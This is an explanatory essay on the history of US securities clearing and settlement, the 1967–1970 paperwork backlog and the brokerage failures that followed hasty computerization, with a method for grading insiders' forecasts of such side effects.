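# How well insiders foresaw the side effects of digitizing financial markets, and what that implies for AI agents

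## The trade cycle, and how to judge a forecast about it

Since the 1960s, securities markets have moved from paper certificates, handwritten ledgers and crowded trading floors to central electronic records, automated clearing and computer trading. Each change solved a problem well known in the industry, but most also caused new ones, from the collapse of brokerage firms that computerized in haste to flash crashes, which are steep price falls that largely reverse within minutes. Some insiders foresaw part of this trouble. Insiders here are the exchange officials, brokers, engineers, regulators and academic specialists who ran, built or studied these systems at the time. Their record matters again now that firms have begun to let AI agents, software that plans and carries out several steps by itself, place orders and make payments. Judging that record requires some knowledge of how a trade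 works and a rule for telling a good forecast from a lucky one.

### From order to safekeeping

Suppose an investor uses a phone app to buy 25 shares of a listed company at $10 each. *What Happens When You Place an Online Stock Order?* (2025), published by FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, describes the first half of the process. The investor's broker checks the order against the law and the firm's own policies, usually by computer. The broker then fills the order itself or sends it to an exchange, to an alternative trading system, where buyers and sellers meet outside the exchanges, or to a wholesale dealer, which often sells from its own inventory. Execution is when a buyer and a seller commit to a price and a quantity. If not enough shares are available on the investor's terms, the order may be filled only in part or not at all.

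The investor now holds a confirmation, but no shares or money have moved. The trade must still be cleared and settled. Clearing means working out who owes what to whom. According to *Electronic Bulls and Bears* (1990), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that then advised the US Congress, clearing confirms the security, quantity, price, date, and identity of the buyer and seller. Settlement is the final exchange of the securities for the money.

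For American shares, two subsidiaries of the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC) do nearly all of this work. The National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) clears the trades, and the Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps the securities and the record of which firm holds them. DTCC's *The Lifecycle of a Trade* gives the order of events. On the day of the trade, the market's computers send the matched details to NSCC, which confirms them with both firms. NSCC then becomes the central counterparty, the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so each firm has a contract with NSCC instead of with the other firm. NSCC tells each firm what that firm owes and sends the same figures to DTC. To settle, DTC moves the shares electronically from the selling firm's account to NSCC's and then to the buying firm's, while the firms' banks move the money.

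DTCC drew that sequence for a cycle of two business days. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, announced in *New “T+1” Settlement Cycle* that the cycle would be one business day from 28 May 2024. In 1989 the normal cycle was five business days. There is pressure to shorten it because prices can move and firms can go bankrupt before a trade settles. The Bachmann Task Force, an industry group that reported in 1992, reasoned from the premise that "time equals risk".

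After settlement the shares stay where they are. DTC's books record how many shares each broker holds, and the broker's books record how many of those belong to the investor. Markets Media reported that DTC had $100.3 trillion of securities in custody in 2025.

A fail is a trade in which the seller has not delivered the securities by the settlement deadline. Fails were common in the period the Office of Technology Assessment studied. In 1989, 8.13% of the net dollar value due through NSCC's main system did not settle on time. NSCC carries a failed delivery forward, combines it with the next day's business and adjusts the amount owed to the current market price. The adjustment limits what NSCC can lose on the position to about one day's price movement.

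It can still lose that much, which is why clearing houses demand margin, the money or collateral that a trader or firm must post against possible losses. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares at $10 and goes bankrupt before it pays. NSCC must still pay the seller $10,000. If the price has dropped to $8, NSCC can resell the shares for only $8,000, and the bankrupt firm's margin has to cover the missing $2,000. In case margin falls short, clearing houses also require members to hold minimum capital and contribute to a shared fund, and as a last resort they can impose a levy on the surviving firms.

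### Netting

Few firms deliver every share they sell, because netting offsets their purchases against their sales so that only the difference has to be delivered or paid. If a firm sells 10,000 shares of one company during the day and buys 9,000, it delivers 1,000 shares instead of sending out 10,000 and waiting for 9,000 to come in. Netting reduces payments in the same way. If the firm sold at $20.00 and bought at $20.10, it is due $200,000 and owes $180,900, so it receives a single payment of $19,100.

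The central counterparty makes this possible on a large scale. The firm may have sold to thirty brokers and bought from twenty others, and a debt to one broker does not cancel a claim on another. Once NSCC has replaced all fifty, the firm's debts and claims are all with NSCC, so it can subtract one from the other. NSCC estimated, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, that netting removed almost 90% of the deliveries and payments otherwise due each day. But the firm's contracts with the fifty brokers no longer exist, so it can collect the $19,100 it is due only from NSCC.

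### When the computers arrived

Computers reached these steps in a different order from the one a trade follows. Price reporting came early: the New York Stock Exchange introduced a faster ticker in 1964 and computer-readable cards for recording trades in 1966. Clearing and delivery lagged, and the resulting paperwork crisis of the late 1960s forced the exchanges to shorten trading hours. The New York exchange's Central Certificate Service began to transfer ownership by computer at about that time, and in 1973 it became DTC. Dealers' quotations went onto screens in 1971 with NASDAQ, and Congress ordered a national clearing system in 1975. Execution changed more slowly. The Pacific Stock Exchange let a computer complete some trades as early as 1969, but in 1990 most American exchanges still automated only in ways that preserved floor professionals' jobs, because, as the Office of Technology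 Assessment observed, electronic execution of large orders threatened the livelihood of powerful people.

### First-order and second-order effects

A first-order effect follows from a change itself, and a second-order effect follows from how people, firms and systems adapt to it. The first-order effect of NSCC's guarantee is that a buyer gets the shares even if the seller goes bankrupt. Because brokers no longer need to care who is on the other side of a trade, they stop investigating one another's finances, trade with firms they might once have refused, and send all their business through NSCC. The second-order effect is that one institution carries a risk once spread thinly among hundreds of firms.

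An engineer can work out most first-order effects from the design. Second-order effects are harder to predict because they depend on how people will behave. The sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, is the classic account of why people get such forecasts wrong. They may lack the knowledge, or make an error, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may also want the immediate result so badly that they do not look past it, or hold values that forbid them to weigh the consequences at all. Merton noted that unanticipated consequences can be welcome. His most important point for judging old forecasts is that a public prediction can change what people do and so prevent itself from coming true.

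### Four questions for an old forecast

An insider's forecast can be tested with four questions.

1. Did the insider name the risk before the event, in a statement with a date on it?
2. Did the statement describe the mechanism correctly, meaning the steps that lead from cause to harm?
3. Did it give a size or a time?
4. Did anyone act on it?

The verdict depends on the risk, the mechanism and what then happened.

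| Verdict | Risk named beforehand? | Mechanism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full warning | Yes | Right | The harm occurred |
| Partial warning | Yes | Wrong or missing | The harm occurred |
| Miss | No, or insiders denied it | None | The harm occurred |
| False alarm | Yes | Right or wrong | The harm did not occur in the form or at the time predicted |

Suppose an engineer at an exchange writes in March that the data line to the clearing house cannot carry twice the present volume, and that if volume doubles, trades will queue overnight and brokers will open the next morning without knowing what they owe. If volume doubles in June and all of this happens, the memorandum is a full warning. It would be a partial warning if the engineer had written only that the line was a worry, or had predicted sabotage. If nobody had written anything, or the exchange's president had assured members that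 the line was sound, the breakdown would be a miss. If volume had doubled and the line had carried the trades, the memorandum would be a false alarm.

Stating a size or a time does not in itself change the verdict on a forecast, but it shows how useful the warning was to decision-makers. "Prices will one day fall sharply" is sure to come true, but it doesn't help a regulator decide what to do now. Precise forecasts are also easier to get wrong. An insider who predicts a breakdown within two years has, strictly, raised a false alarm if it comes in the fifth, while a vaguer colleague with the same theory gets credit for a full warning. It is fairer to record how late the event came alongside the verdict.

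Whether anyone acted on a warning matters for the reason Merton gave. If the exchange adds a second data line in April, nothing fails in June and the engineer looks like an alarmist. Before calling a prediction a false alarm, a historian has to check whether somebody fixed the problem. Calling something a miss takes similar care, because the historian can judge only from the records that survive. Someone may have given the warning over the telephone, or in a file that the firm has since thrown away.

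Real statements are often less tidy than the engineer's. At a meeting of experts in August 1989, Robert Woldow of NSCC said that he could envision NSCC failing only after a major outside shock, such as a collapse of large banks that brought down its clearing banks or biggest members. He described a risk and how it could come about, but not its size or timing. NSCC still operates, so his statement is neither a warning that came true nor a false alarm. He also implicitly denied that a fault inside NSCC could bring it down, so if one ever did, that would count as a miss.

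### Hindsight and the warnings that survive

Anyone who grades old forecasts already knows what happened, and that knowledge distorts judgment. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Participants, all students in Israel, read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four groups were given a false ending.

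Fischhoff ran six versions, which allowed 24 comparisons between people who had read an ending and people who had not. In all 24, participants gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one version, people who had read no ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, and people who had read that the British won gave them 57.2%. The ending also changed how relevant readers found particular facts. Readers who believed the British had won rated the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.78 for relevance on a seven-point scale, and readers who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

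Fischhoff ran two more experiments to test whether people could ignore the ending. When he asked new participants to answer as if they did not know it, the gap barely narrowed, to 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess what uninformed students had answered, the gap was 8.7 points. In a related study, people estimated the likelihood of possible results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred.

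Fischhoff granted that people judging a forecast may fairly learn something from the outcome, since an event that happened was perhaps likelier than it looked. He was troubled that they did not notice the change in their own minds. Later evidence mostly supports him. More than 800 papers had dealt with the bias by the time of *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review that covers settings from labor disputes to medical diagnosis. Direct replications of the 1975 experiments have had more mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a moderately large effect, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The bias is hard to doubt, but its size in any one setting is uncertain.

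For the history of markets, this means that a retired official's recollection of having warned everyone is worth little without the memorandum. Even with the memorandum, a modern reader will first notice the one sentence that came true. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quoted, wrote of Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." The remedy is to read the whole document and count how many other dangers its author feared just as strongly.

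The second trap is that people remember the warnings that came true. Suppose forty newsletter writers each predict a crash in one year out of every ten, chosen at random. In any given year, about four of them are predicting one. When a crash comes, journalists find the four or so writers who predicted it, and nobody reprints the other thirty-six or so predictions from that decade.

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, the management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang showed something similar among professionals. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. Those who do are more likely to overreact to a single sign, so a correct extreme call can be evidence of poor judgment. Denrell and Fang tested this on three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*. The analyst with the most correct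 extreme calls, six, had the worst record overall. That analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5%, against an average of 17.4% for the others, Denrell said in the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013). Another forecaster correctly called high inflation after visiting a California maker of $250 jeans that could not keep up with demand. In the two preceding periods, that forecaster had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

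Denrell and Fang studied forecasts of a single number, which a person can get right by luck. It is much harder to guess a chain of causes in the right order and with the right institutions, so a correct mechanism is better evidence of understanding than a correct warning. Even so, judging someone who got one forecast right requires finding their other predictions. A historian who works backward from a disaster will mostly find warnings that came true, while grading every prediction in a hearing transcript or official study also turns up the false alarms.

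## The paperwork backlog of 1967–1970

In 1967 Americans began to trade shares faster than their brokers could move the stock certificates that proved ownership. The exchanges shortened their hours and later closed one day a week, but many brokers still ran days or weeks behind. Exchange officials, regulators and brokers made statements with known dates about volume and paperwork, both before and during the backlog.

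### How a stock changed hands on paper

*Certificates and Computers* (Wells, 2000), a history of the period, describes how shares passed from seller to buyer. The seller signed the stock certificate before a notary and handed it over for delivery to the buyer. It then went to the company's transfer agent, usually a large bank, which recorded the new owner so that dividends would go to the right person, and issued a new certificate. Certificates for more than 100 shares were rare, so someone who bought 500 shares usually received five. By one estimate, companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange had to issue 100 million new certificates in 1968.

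Some trades needed less paper because many investors left their stock with their broker, which held it in the firm's own name, and the exchanges' clearing houses netted their members' trades each day. Over-the-counter stocks, which dealers traded by telephone from offices across the country, had no such clearing system outside New York. Nearly every trade in them required a certificate, usually sent by mail. The SEC's Special Study (1963), a report to Congress, gives an insurance executive's example of the waste. An investor sells a block of stock that passes through three dealers to a large fund. Each dealer registers the shares in its own name before passing them on, so the transfer agent has to cancel the certificates and issue new ones each time.

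The broker also had to record all this in two sets of books, an ordinary cash ledger and a stock record. The stock record counted shares, because prices kept moving after a trade. It listed every share twice, once under its owner and once under its location, such as the firm's vault or a bank that held it as collateral. The two entries had to match for each security, since 100 shares of General Motors could not balance 100 shares of Ford. At the end of each day, the stock record also had to agree with the cash ledger. A single purchase or sale could take as many as 68 steps.

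Suppose a clerk correctly enters a customer's 100 common shares under the owner's name but, when recording where they are held, enters them as preferred shares in the same company. The books now show 100 common shares that the firm owes but cannot locate, and 100 preferred shares that have no owner. If the customer sells the common stock before anyone traces the mistake, the firm may miss the delivery deadline, which makes the trade a fail.

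### One firm's error, another firm's fail

Suppose dealer A sells shares to dealer B, who has already sold them to dealer C. If A misplaces the certificate, B cannot deliver to C, even though B's clerks have done nothing wrong. The Special Study pointed out that B also bears a price risk. If A goes bankrupt and the stock rises, B must buy shares at the higher price to satisfy C and cannot recover the difference from A.

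Fails also tied up money. A selling broker had to pay its customer on the settlement date but collected nothing from the buying broker until it delivered the certificate. Regulators counted stock that a buying broker had not yet received as part of that broker's debt. Brokers needed at least $50 of capital for every $1,000 of debt, so another firm's delay could limit how much business a broker was allowed to do.

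Errors in the records also spread from firm to firm. If one firm recorded a trade wrongly, the other firm's clerks could not match it and marked it "DK", for "don't know". Both firms' back offices, which processed trades and kept records, then had to search for the mistake. Accountants who studied the crisis concluded that "the operations sins of one company were visited upon others."

### The course of the backlog

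By the middle of 1967 many firms were struggling. According to the New York Stock Exchange's *Crisis in the Securities Industry* (1971), a chronology written for Congress, the exchange closed 90 minutes early on nine business days that August. It shortened trading again from 22 January to early March 1968, and in February the industry extended the settlement deadline from four business days to five. The exchange did not begin collecting monthly figures on fails until April 1968. Those figures cover its members' trades in all markets, while the trade and share counts below cover only the New York exchange.

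| Month | Total fails ($ billion) | Fails over 30 days old ($ million) | Trades per day (thousand) | Shares per day (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1968 | 2.67 | 478 | 49.9 | 14.8 |
| July 1968 | 3.68 | 837 | 47.2 | 14.3 |
| October 1968 | 3.36 | 586 | 45.7 | 15.1 |
| December 1968 | 4.13 | 650 | 45.4 | 14.9 |
| August 1969 | 1.40 | 166 | 26.5 | 9.6 |
| July 1970 | 0.78 | 38 | 25.3 | 10.4 |
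| February 1971 | 1.80 | 70 | 45.7 | 19.5 |

From 12 June 1968, all the stock markets closed on Wednesdays so that clerks could catch up. William Jaenike, who later ran DTC, recalled in DTCC's *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation* that the closings only "push[ed] the volume into the remaining trading days and hours." The exchange's trading hours fell by 12% in 1968 while its share volume rose by 16%, which is consistent with his recollection. Exchange executives worried that clerks were treating Wednesday as a holiday.

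Old fails did decline in the second half of the year, but the exchange changed other rules at the same time. From August 1968, a firm that had not delivered a listed stock within 50 days of the deadline had to buy the shares in the market and deliver them. From December, overdue deliveries also reduced the capital that a firm could count toward its required minimum. By June the exchange had restricted 47 firms, with measures ranging from limits on advertising to caps on the number of orders they could accept. Because these measures overlapped, the monthly figures cannot show how much each contributed to the decline.

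Total fails peaked in December 1968, when a flu epidemic and the Christmas holidays left the back offices short of staff. Against the SEC's request, the exchanges decided to reopen on Wednesdays in January 1969, with a four-hour trading day. "What will happen now? God only knows," one broker said. Fails fell to $1.40 billion by August. The SEC's fear did not come true, though the shorter day and a decline in trading contributed to the fall.

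Lower volume explains only part of the recovery. The New York exchange handled 45,700 trades a day in both October 1968 and February 1971, but total fails were 46% lower in the later month, and fails more than 30 days old were 88% lower. By then firms had more experienced clerks and working computers, and a central depository let brokers transfer many shares without moving certificates.

Fails measured only the deliveries that brokers knew they had missed, and a firm that lost control of its records could have worse problems. On 31 May 1968 Lehman Brothers held $473 million of securities whose owners it could not identify, and owed $220 million of securities that it could not find. The SEC's *Management and Operational Deficiencies* (1971) traced both discrepancies to a change from manual to automated bookkeeping that April. Lehman cut the two figures to $61 million and $54 million by the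 end of July. In August the firm's auditors sent in 80 to 100 experienced people, and by 30 November about $3.5 million remained on each side.

### The forecast of ten million shares

A study that the New York Stock Exchange commissioned in 1965 projected that daily trading volume would double from five million shares to ten million by 1975. Daily volume averaged ten million shares in 1967 and more than twelve million in 1968.

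Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year, and doubling in two years means about 41%. At the forecast rate, the exchange would have handled about 6.2 million shares a day in 1968. A brokerage firm that had staffed its back office for that volume would have had about half the capacity it needed.

The forecast was reasonable when it was made. Volume had grown about 6% a year, from two million shares a day in 1950 to five million in 1965, and the forecast was slightly above that trend. It also assumed much faster growth than the exchange's previous forecast. In its 1962 annual report, the exchange had expected volume to rise 4% a year, from about four million shares a day to nearly eight million in 1980. Trading passed that level in 1967, thirteen years early.

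Firms could not have predicted a change in investors' behavior from the trend. Wells attributes the surge partly to the government's inflationary spending and partly to mutual fund managers, who had come to believe that aggressive trading earned the best returns. A single projected path also did not show firms how high volume might go on a busy day. On 25 days in 1968, volume exceeded the record set in the crash of October 1929.

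Share volume was also an imperfect measure of clerical work. A clerk needs about as many ledger entries for a trade of 400 shares as for one of 300, so anyone planning a back office needed a forecast of trades. Between April 1968 and July 1970, shares traded per day fell by 30%, but trades per day fell by 49%, because the average trade had grown from 296 shares to 409.

The 1965 study correctly forecast how far trading volume would rise, but volume reached that level eight years earlier than projected. The study did not name a breakdown as a risk, so it did not foresee the backlog. Its projection may even have done harm by suggesting that firms had a decade to prepare.

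### Why firms waited for relief

Many brokers expected the surge in trading in 1967 to be temporary. Between the 1880s and the 1960s, volume on the New York exchange had never risen three years in a row. A firm that hired clerks for a boom could dismiss them afterward, but one that bought a mainframe computer, for as much as $1 million, or signed a long lease on one would still be paying for it after business fell. Most firms were partnerships or closely held companies with little capital to spare, so waiting was reasonable for each of them if the old pattern held. But that pattern was already breaking down. By the exchange's own account, volume had been climbing fairly steadily since the early 1960s.

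The industry's leaders had also learned their trade in the Depression, when customers were scarce. The senior partner of one leading firm explained that "you survived if you had sales," however good or bad the back office was. Even some of the largest firms had no partner working full time on operations. Member firms increased their sales force from 38,500 to 52,500 during 1967 and 1968. In May 1968 the exchange estimated that they employed 28,000 clerks and needed 9,000 more.

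Hiring clerks was harder than the plan assumed. In *Wall Street*, a Time magazine report on the shortage, a brokerage executive joked that clerical workers no longer applied for jobs but came "for coffee and doughnuts" to discuss their careers. Half the clerks left every year, so firms had to find about 14,000 replacements a year to keep a staff of 28,000. Many of the new clerks made mistakes that others had to correct.

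The delay also made mistakes more expensive to fix. The SEC found that firms put off searching for errors until volume fell, because their staff were already working overtime on current trades. A clerk can often recover a misdelivered certificate in the first few days, but after two years the firm would probably have to buy replacement shares with its own money.

Trading fell 7% across all the exchanges in 1969, but even in August, the quietest month in the exchange's figures, volume was nearly twice the 1965 level. The forecast of relief was wrong, and it is a clear example of the error Merton described, assuming that what worked before will work again.

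### What regulators and early adopters had seen

Brokers went through a smaller version of the same crisis in the spring of 1961. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which regulated over-the-counter dealers, surveyed its members. Among the more than half who replied, undelivered securities had risen from $657 million to $1.49 billion in four months. In May, NASD chairman William Claflin told the board that failed deliveries had jumped in April even though trading volume had slipped, and he blamed exhaustion in the back offices. He asked "how close firms were coming to losing control of their overall position."

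The emergency Claflin described soon passed as the market cooled. Seven years later firms lost control in the way Claflin had described, so the statement deserves credit as a full, early warning. The industry soon forgot the earlier emergency. In February 1969 Robert Haack, president of the New York Stock Exchange, told Congress that before 1967 "there had never been a serious records-keeping problem for the industry."

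The Special Study reported in 1963 that fails rose whenever trading was heavy, and warned that existing methods of handling and delivering securities might "prove inadequate to meet any sustained increase in volume." It added that excessive fails could endanger brokers' finances. The warning identified the right mechanism but did not say how large the problem would be or when it would come. For timing, the study had only the exchange's projection of nearly eight million shares a day in 1980. A reader who trusted that projection could accept the whole warning and still see no urgency.

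The staff also proposed remedies. They suggested a study of compulsory buy-ins, which the exchange introduced five years later. They called over-the-counter clearing promising, but in 1968 it covered only about a quarter of that market, and nationwide clearing did not begin until 1972. They urged the industry to move fewer certificates. The exchange began work on a central depository in 1964, but it was not fully running until after the worst of the backlog had passed.

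The SEC's study was hopeful about automation. It praised the Midwest Stock Exchange, which by November 1962 was keeping the books of 20 member firms on a central computer system and converting ten more. In the study's summary volume, the SEC observed that almost all large firms already relied on electronic data processing and could not have done business without it. It called the equipment a valuable tool for supervising branch offices but cautioned that "no machine alone can supervise men."

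Only 13 pages of the five-part report covered delivery problems. The covering letter to Congress (SEC, 1963) left out the warning about them. In it, SEC chairman William Cary concentrated on unqualified salesmen, bad investment advice and speculative new issues, and wrote that the structure of the markets did not require "dramatic reconstruction."

The Special Study also recorded a fear held by James Day, president of the Midwest exchange. He worried that if prices fell sharply while millions of dollars of deliveries were late, buyers would cancel their purchases and ruin "any number of houses." Time repeated the idea in the summer of 1968. Prices did fall steeply in 1969 and 1970, but by then the industry had cleared most of the backlog, which may be why Day's prediction did not come true. Firms did fail afterward, but Wells blames lost revenue, old record errors and vanishing capital.

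Some firms had prepared. In October 1957, at the second annual automation seminar of a brokers' association, Pinkerton (1957), in *An Evaluation of Automation for Stock Exchange Firms*, quoted the New York exchange's president urging members to adopt modern equipment. The exchange told Congress in 1971 that many members had installed and learned to use automated equipment well before 1967, though it had an interest in saying so and gave no names or numbers. It also conceded that even the most efficient firms suffered, because they could not avoid trading with the others.

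### "Confined to individual firms"

That concession contradicted what most insiders had believed. A congressional report, which Wells quotes, found that until 1969 the SEC and the industry saw the trouble as "confined to individual firms" and no threat to the industry as a whole. They had some grounds for this view, since the exchange's trading floor and ticker worked well throughout, and some firms kept good books while others lost track of theirs. The exchange also supervised its members one at a time, through audits and questionnaires, so its staff encountered each problem as one firm's problem.

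By the summer of 1968, there was evidence against the belief that the trouble was limited to a few badly run brokers. The exchanges would hardly have closed every stock market on Wednesdays if it had been. As much as 75% of the fails more than 30 days old were in over-the-counter stocks, where the New York exchange had no direct authority and one dealer's late delivery could hold up a chain of others. Officials understood that paperwork was piling up across the industry, but they failed to foresee that the errors in it would become debts that many firms would have to pay at the same time. By the end of 1970, nearly a sixth of the country's brokerage firms had gone out of business.

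## How hasty computerization helped to bring down brokerage firms

By late 1968 most brokers had stopped waiting for trading to slow and had begun buying computers. Members of the New York Stock Exchange spent $28.5 million on computer systems in 1966, $61.8 million in 1968 and $100 million in each of the next two years, according to Wells. In October 1968 Ralph Saul, president of the American Stock Exchange, welcomed the firms' commitment to "large overhead expenditures." Time called Wall Street's slowness to mechanize a fundamental cause of its paperwork troubles. Computers eventually solved many of the record-keeping problems, but by then some of the firms that had bought them no longer existed.

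### The changeover

A computer could post each trade to the cash ledger and the stock record and balance the two, which saved clerks several steps. But it could not correct errors in the balances a firm loaded into it. If the old stock record showed 500 shares under the wrong customer's name at the changeover, the new one did too. Programmers called this "garbage in, garbage out." Brokers' accounts were also so complicated that firms often needed new software, and some used it before testing it properly. Even specialists underestimated the job. Schussel (1969) described brokerage accounting systems in the trade magazine *Datamation*. He was supervising such projects for the software company Informatics that year and later recalled being surprised at how complicated they were.

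The standard protection is to keep the old books alongside the new system for a while and compare the two every day. Clerks can then find a discrepancy while it is still traceable, and the firm has a complete record if the computer fails. But keeping both takes extra staff, and in 1968 Wall Street was thousands of clerks short. That shortage had driven firms to buy computers, and it probably also kept them from installing the computers safely. Many brokers gave up their manual books when the computer went into service, and a few dismissed their senior clerks, who were paid the most. When the new system broke down, as it nearly always did at first, the firm had a gap in its records.

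McDonnell & Co., a firm with more than 50,000 customers, expected to have an advanced computer system running by the summer of 1968, but the system, which cost $3 million, did not work. One executive compared the result to a car that was a Rolls Royce in front and a Model T behind. By late 1968 McDonnell had 4,500 errors in its customers' accounts, $872,000 in uncollected dividends, and $9 million of securities whose owners it could not identify. It was also renting computer time from other firms.

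Firms short of cash were tempted to sell securities that had no known owner. F.I. duPont & Co., the third-largest broker, did so in 1970 to improve its capital position. If an owner then turned up, the firm had to buy the shares back at the current price. According to the SEC, duPont's treasurer said in 1971 that the firm would stop selling such securities because of bad experiences of this kind. Meanwhile, duPont had given the lowest priority to searching for securities that it owed but could not find.

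### Costs that did not fall with trading

The fixed costs that had made brokers wary of computers began to strain firms in 1969, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates and investors moved their money out of shares. The exchange members' commission income fell 36%, from $3.25 billion in 1968 to $2.08 billion in 1970. Salesmen's pay fell almost as sharply, because most of them worked on commission. But the cost of premises and equipment rose 29% over the same period, from $237 million to $304 million, and clerical and administrative costs fell only 11%, because firms still needed people to correct the errors of 1968.

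Losses from those errors grew at the same time. Members wrote off $13.9 million in errors and bad debts in 1965, $93 million in 1968 and $107.7 million in 1969. These write-offs rose from 7% of members' profits in 1968 to 19% in 1969, mainly because profits, before partners' pay and taxes, fell from $1.36 billion to $574 million.

Fred Stock, an official of the New York exchange, told brokers' accountants in October 1970 that some firms had assured the exchange their operations were basically under control, and that these firms later suffered the worst squeeze on profits.

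### Capital that could leave

A firm with ample capital could have absorbed such losses. As late as 1963, a government report had praised the generous capital of the exchange's members and how the exchange regulated it. Trading then tripled, and capital did not keep up. At the end of 1968, members that dealt with the public had $4 billion of capital. Members needed about $20 billion to finance their daily business, and they borrowed most of that money short-term.

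The capital was also less stable than it looked. Much of it was invested in shares, so it shrank when the market fell. About a third was subordinated debt, meaning loans that would be repaid only after the firm's other creditors if it went bankrupt. These lenders could usually withdraw their money on ninety days' notice, and so could the partners at most firms. Anyone who suspected hidden losses therefore had a reason to withdraw before they came to light, and each withdrawal left the remaining investors with less capital to absorb losses. By the end of 1970 the members' capital had fallen to $3.1 billion.

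Hayden, Stone, another of the largest brokers, had both weaknesses. Early in 1970, under pressure from the exchange, the firm persuaded investors from Oklahoma to lend it $17 million in stock. Most of the shares were speculative and had soared in 1968. When the market dropped in April, the stock's value fell to $9 million, leaving the firm short of capital again.

### Ratios computed from bad records

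The exchange judged a firm's health by comparing its debts with its net capital, a conservative measure of what the firm could turn into cash. Subordinated loans counted as capital. A member could owe up to $20 for each dollar of net capital. The calculation relied on the firm's own books, and Felix Rohatyn, an investment banker who helped the exchange manage the crisis, said that figures from firms with huge back-office problems were "meaningless."

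The exchange weakened the ratio further in May 1969. Until then, it had subtracted from a firm's capital the value of any securities the firm owed but could not find. On 6 May it dropped this deduction from its main calculation and showed the stricter figure only in an accompanying note. The table, from the SEC's figures, gives the missing securities from the 1969 audits and the ratio under each method. Net worth here excludes subordinated loans, so a firm's missing securities could exceed its net worth while it still had some net capital.

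| Firm | Missing securities ($ million) | Share of net worth | Debt per $1 of net capital, new method | Old method | What became of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch | 9.4 | 3% | $9.28 | $10.08 | Survived |
| Dean Witter | 2.7 | 15% | $12.08 | $13.42 | Survived |
| Goodbody | 18.0 | 68% | $19.80 | $451.80 | Taken over by Merrill Lynch |
| Hayden, Stone | 8.9 | 82% | $17.28 | $94.92 | Broken up in a rescue |
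| Blair | 2.9 | 202% | $12.26 | $43.21 | Liquidated |
| Dempsey-Tegeler | 12.1 | 213% | $21.69 | No capital left | Liquidated |

Goodbody passed the test by 20 cents. Its two ratios imply net capital of about $19 million, which the missing securities would have reduced to about $1 million.

At Dempsey-Tegeler, auditors estimated that one good accountant and two or three assistants could sort out some $8 million of doubtful deliveries in a month. They had recommended this work three months earlier, but the firm had declined to do it. In January 1970 the firm lost $700,000, yet its capital shortfall shrank remarkably because it had moved the doubtful deliveries into a new account. When SEC staff asked about this, an exchange official admitted to not following everything that had happened but was sure there were some securities.

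Robert Haack, the exchange's president, defended its leniency by saying that literal enforcement would probably have put half of Wall Street out of business and that the exchange could not have paid for that many liquidations. In March 1970 he announced that all 25 of its largest members met the capital rule. This was strictly true, but he knew that some of them passed only through optimistic forecasts and creative accounting. The exchange feared that candor would set off the withdrawals it was trying to prevent. Outside auditors did not provide the missing scrutiny. Clurman, Rom and Mihaly (1971), of the New York Attorney General's office, investigated how accountants had reported on brokers and threatened to seek strict state legislation unless the profession and regulators quickly changed their practices.

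### Mergers, liquidations and federal insurance

The New York Stock Exchange preferred to merge weak firms with strong ones, and the official in charge, Lee Arning, arranged as many as eighty mergers. By the exchange's count, 129 member organizations closed, merged or sold themselves in 1969 and 1970. Ten were insolvent by the summer of 1970. The exchange estimated that liquidating them would cost $53 million, more than twice what it held in the trust fund that protected customers of failed members. It therefore added $30 million that it had been saving for a new building.

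Goodbody, the fourth-largest broker, came next. Withdrawals, operating losses and newly discovered errors had cost it more than $20 million of capital over the summer, leaving about $40 million. In October its accountants found another $7.5 million of debts that a computer fault had concealed. The exchange gave Goodbody ten days to raise $15 million. Merrill Lynch supplied the money and took over the firm, on condition that the exchange cover up to $20 million of losses from Goodbody's books. Merrill later put those losses at $24.3 million. Ross Perot, whose company ran duPont's data processing, provided $40 million to rescue that broker, then put it into bankruptcy in 1974.

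Three smaller brokers collapsed in August 1970, and at first the exchange refused to protect their customers. The industry, which had resisted federal insurance, now wanted it. The Securities Investor Protection Act, which President Nixon signed at the end of December, created a corporation to insure each customer's account for up to $50,000 of securities and $20,000 of cash. The industry paid for the insurance through a levy, and the Treasury backed it with a $1 billion line of credit. Senator Edmund Muskie, who had proposed an earlier insurance bill, had objected that the industry's version would make the government pay for a catastrophe it had little power to prevent. Congress responded by giving the SEC clear authority over brokers' capital.

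The Act also required the SEC to study what had gone wrong. The SEC's *Study of Unsafe and Unsound Practices of Brokers and Dealers* (1971) described the rules that followed. The exchange cut the maximum debt from $20 per dollar of net capital to $15, and barred investors from withdrawing capital if that would push debt above $12 per dollar. Brokers had to count all their securities every quarter and telegraph the SEC at once if their books fell behind.

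### Computers or the bear market?

For the industry as a whole, the fall in trading did far more damage than the computers. The members' profits dropped by $782 million between 1968 and 1969, while their losses from errors and bad debts rose by $15 million. The $100 million they spent on computers in 1969 was about 2.5% of their expenses.

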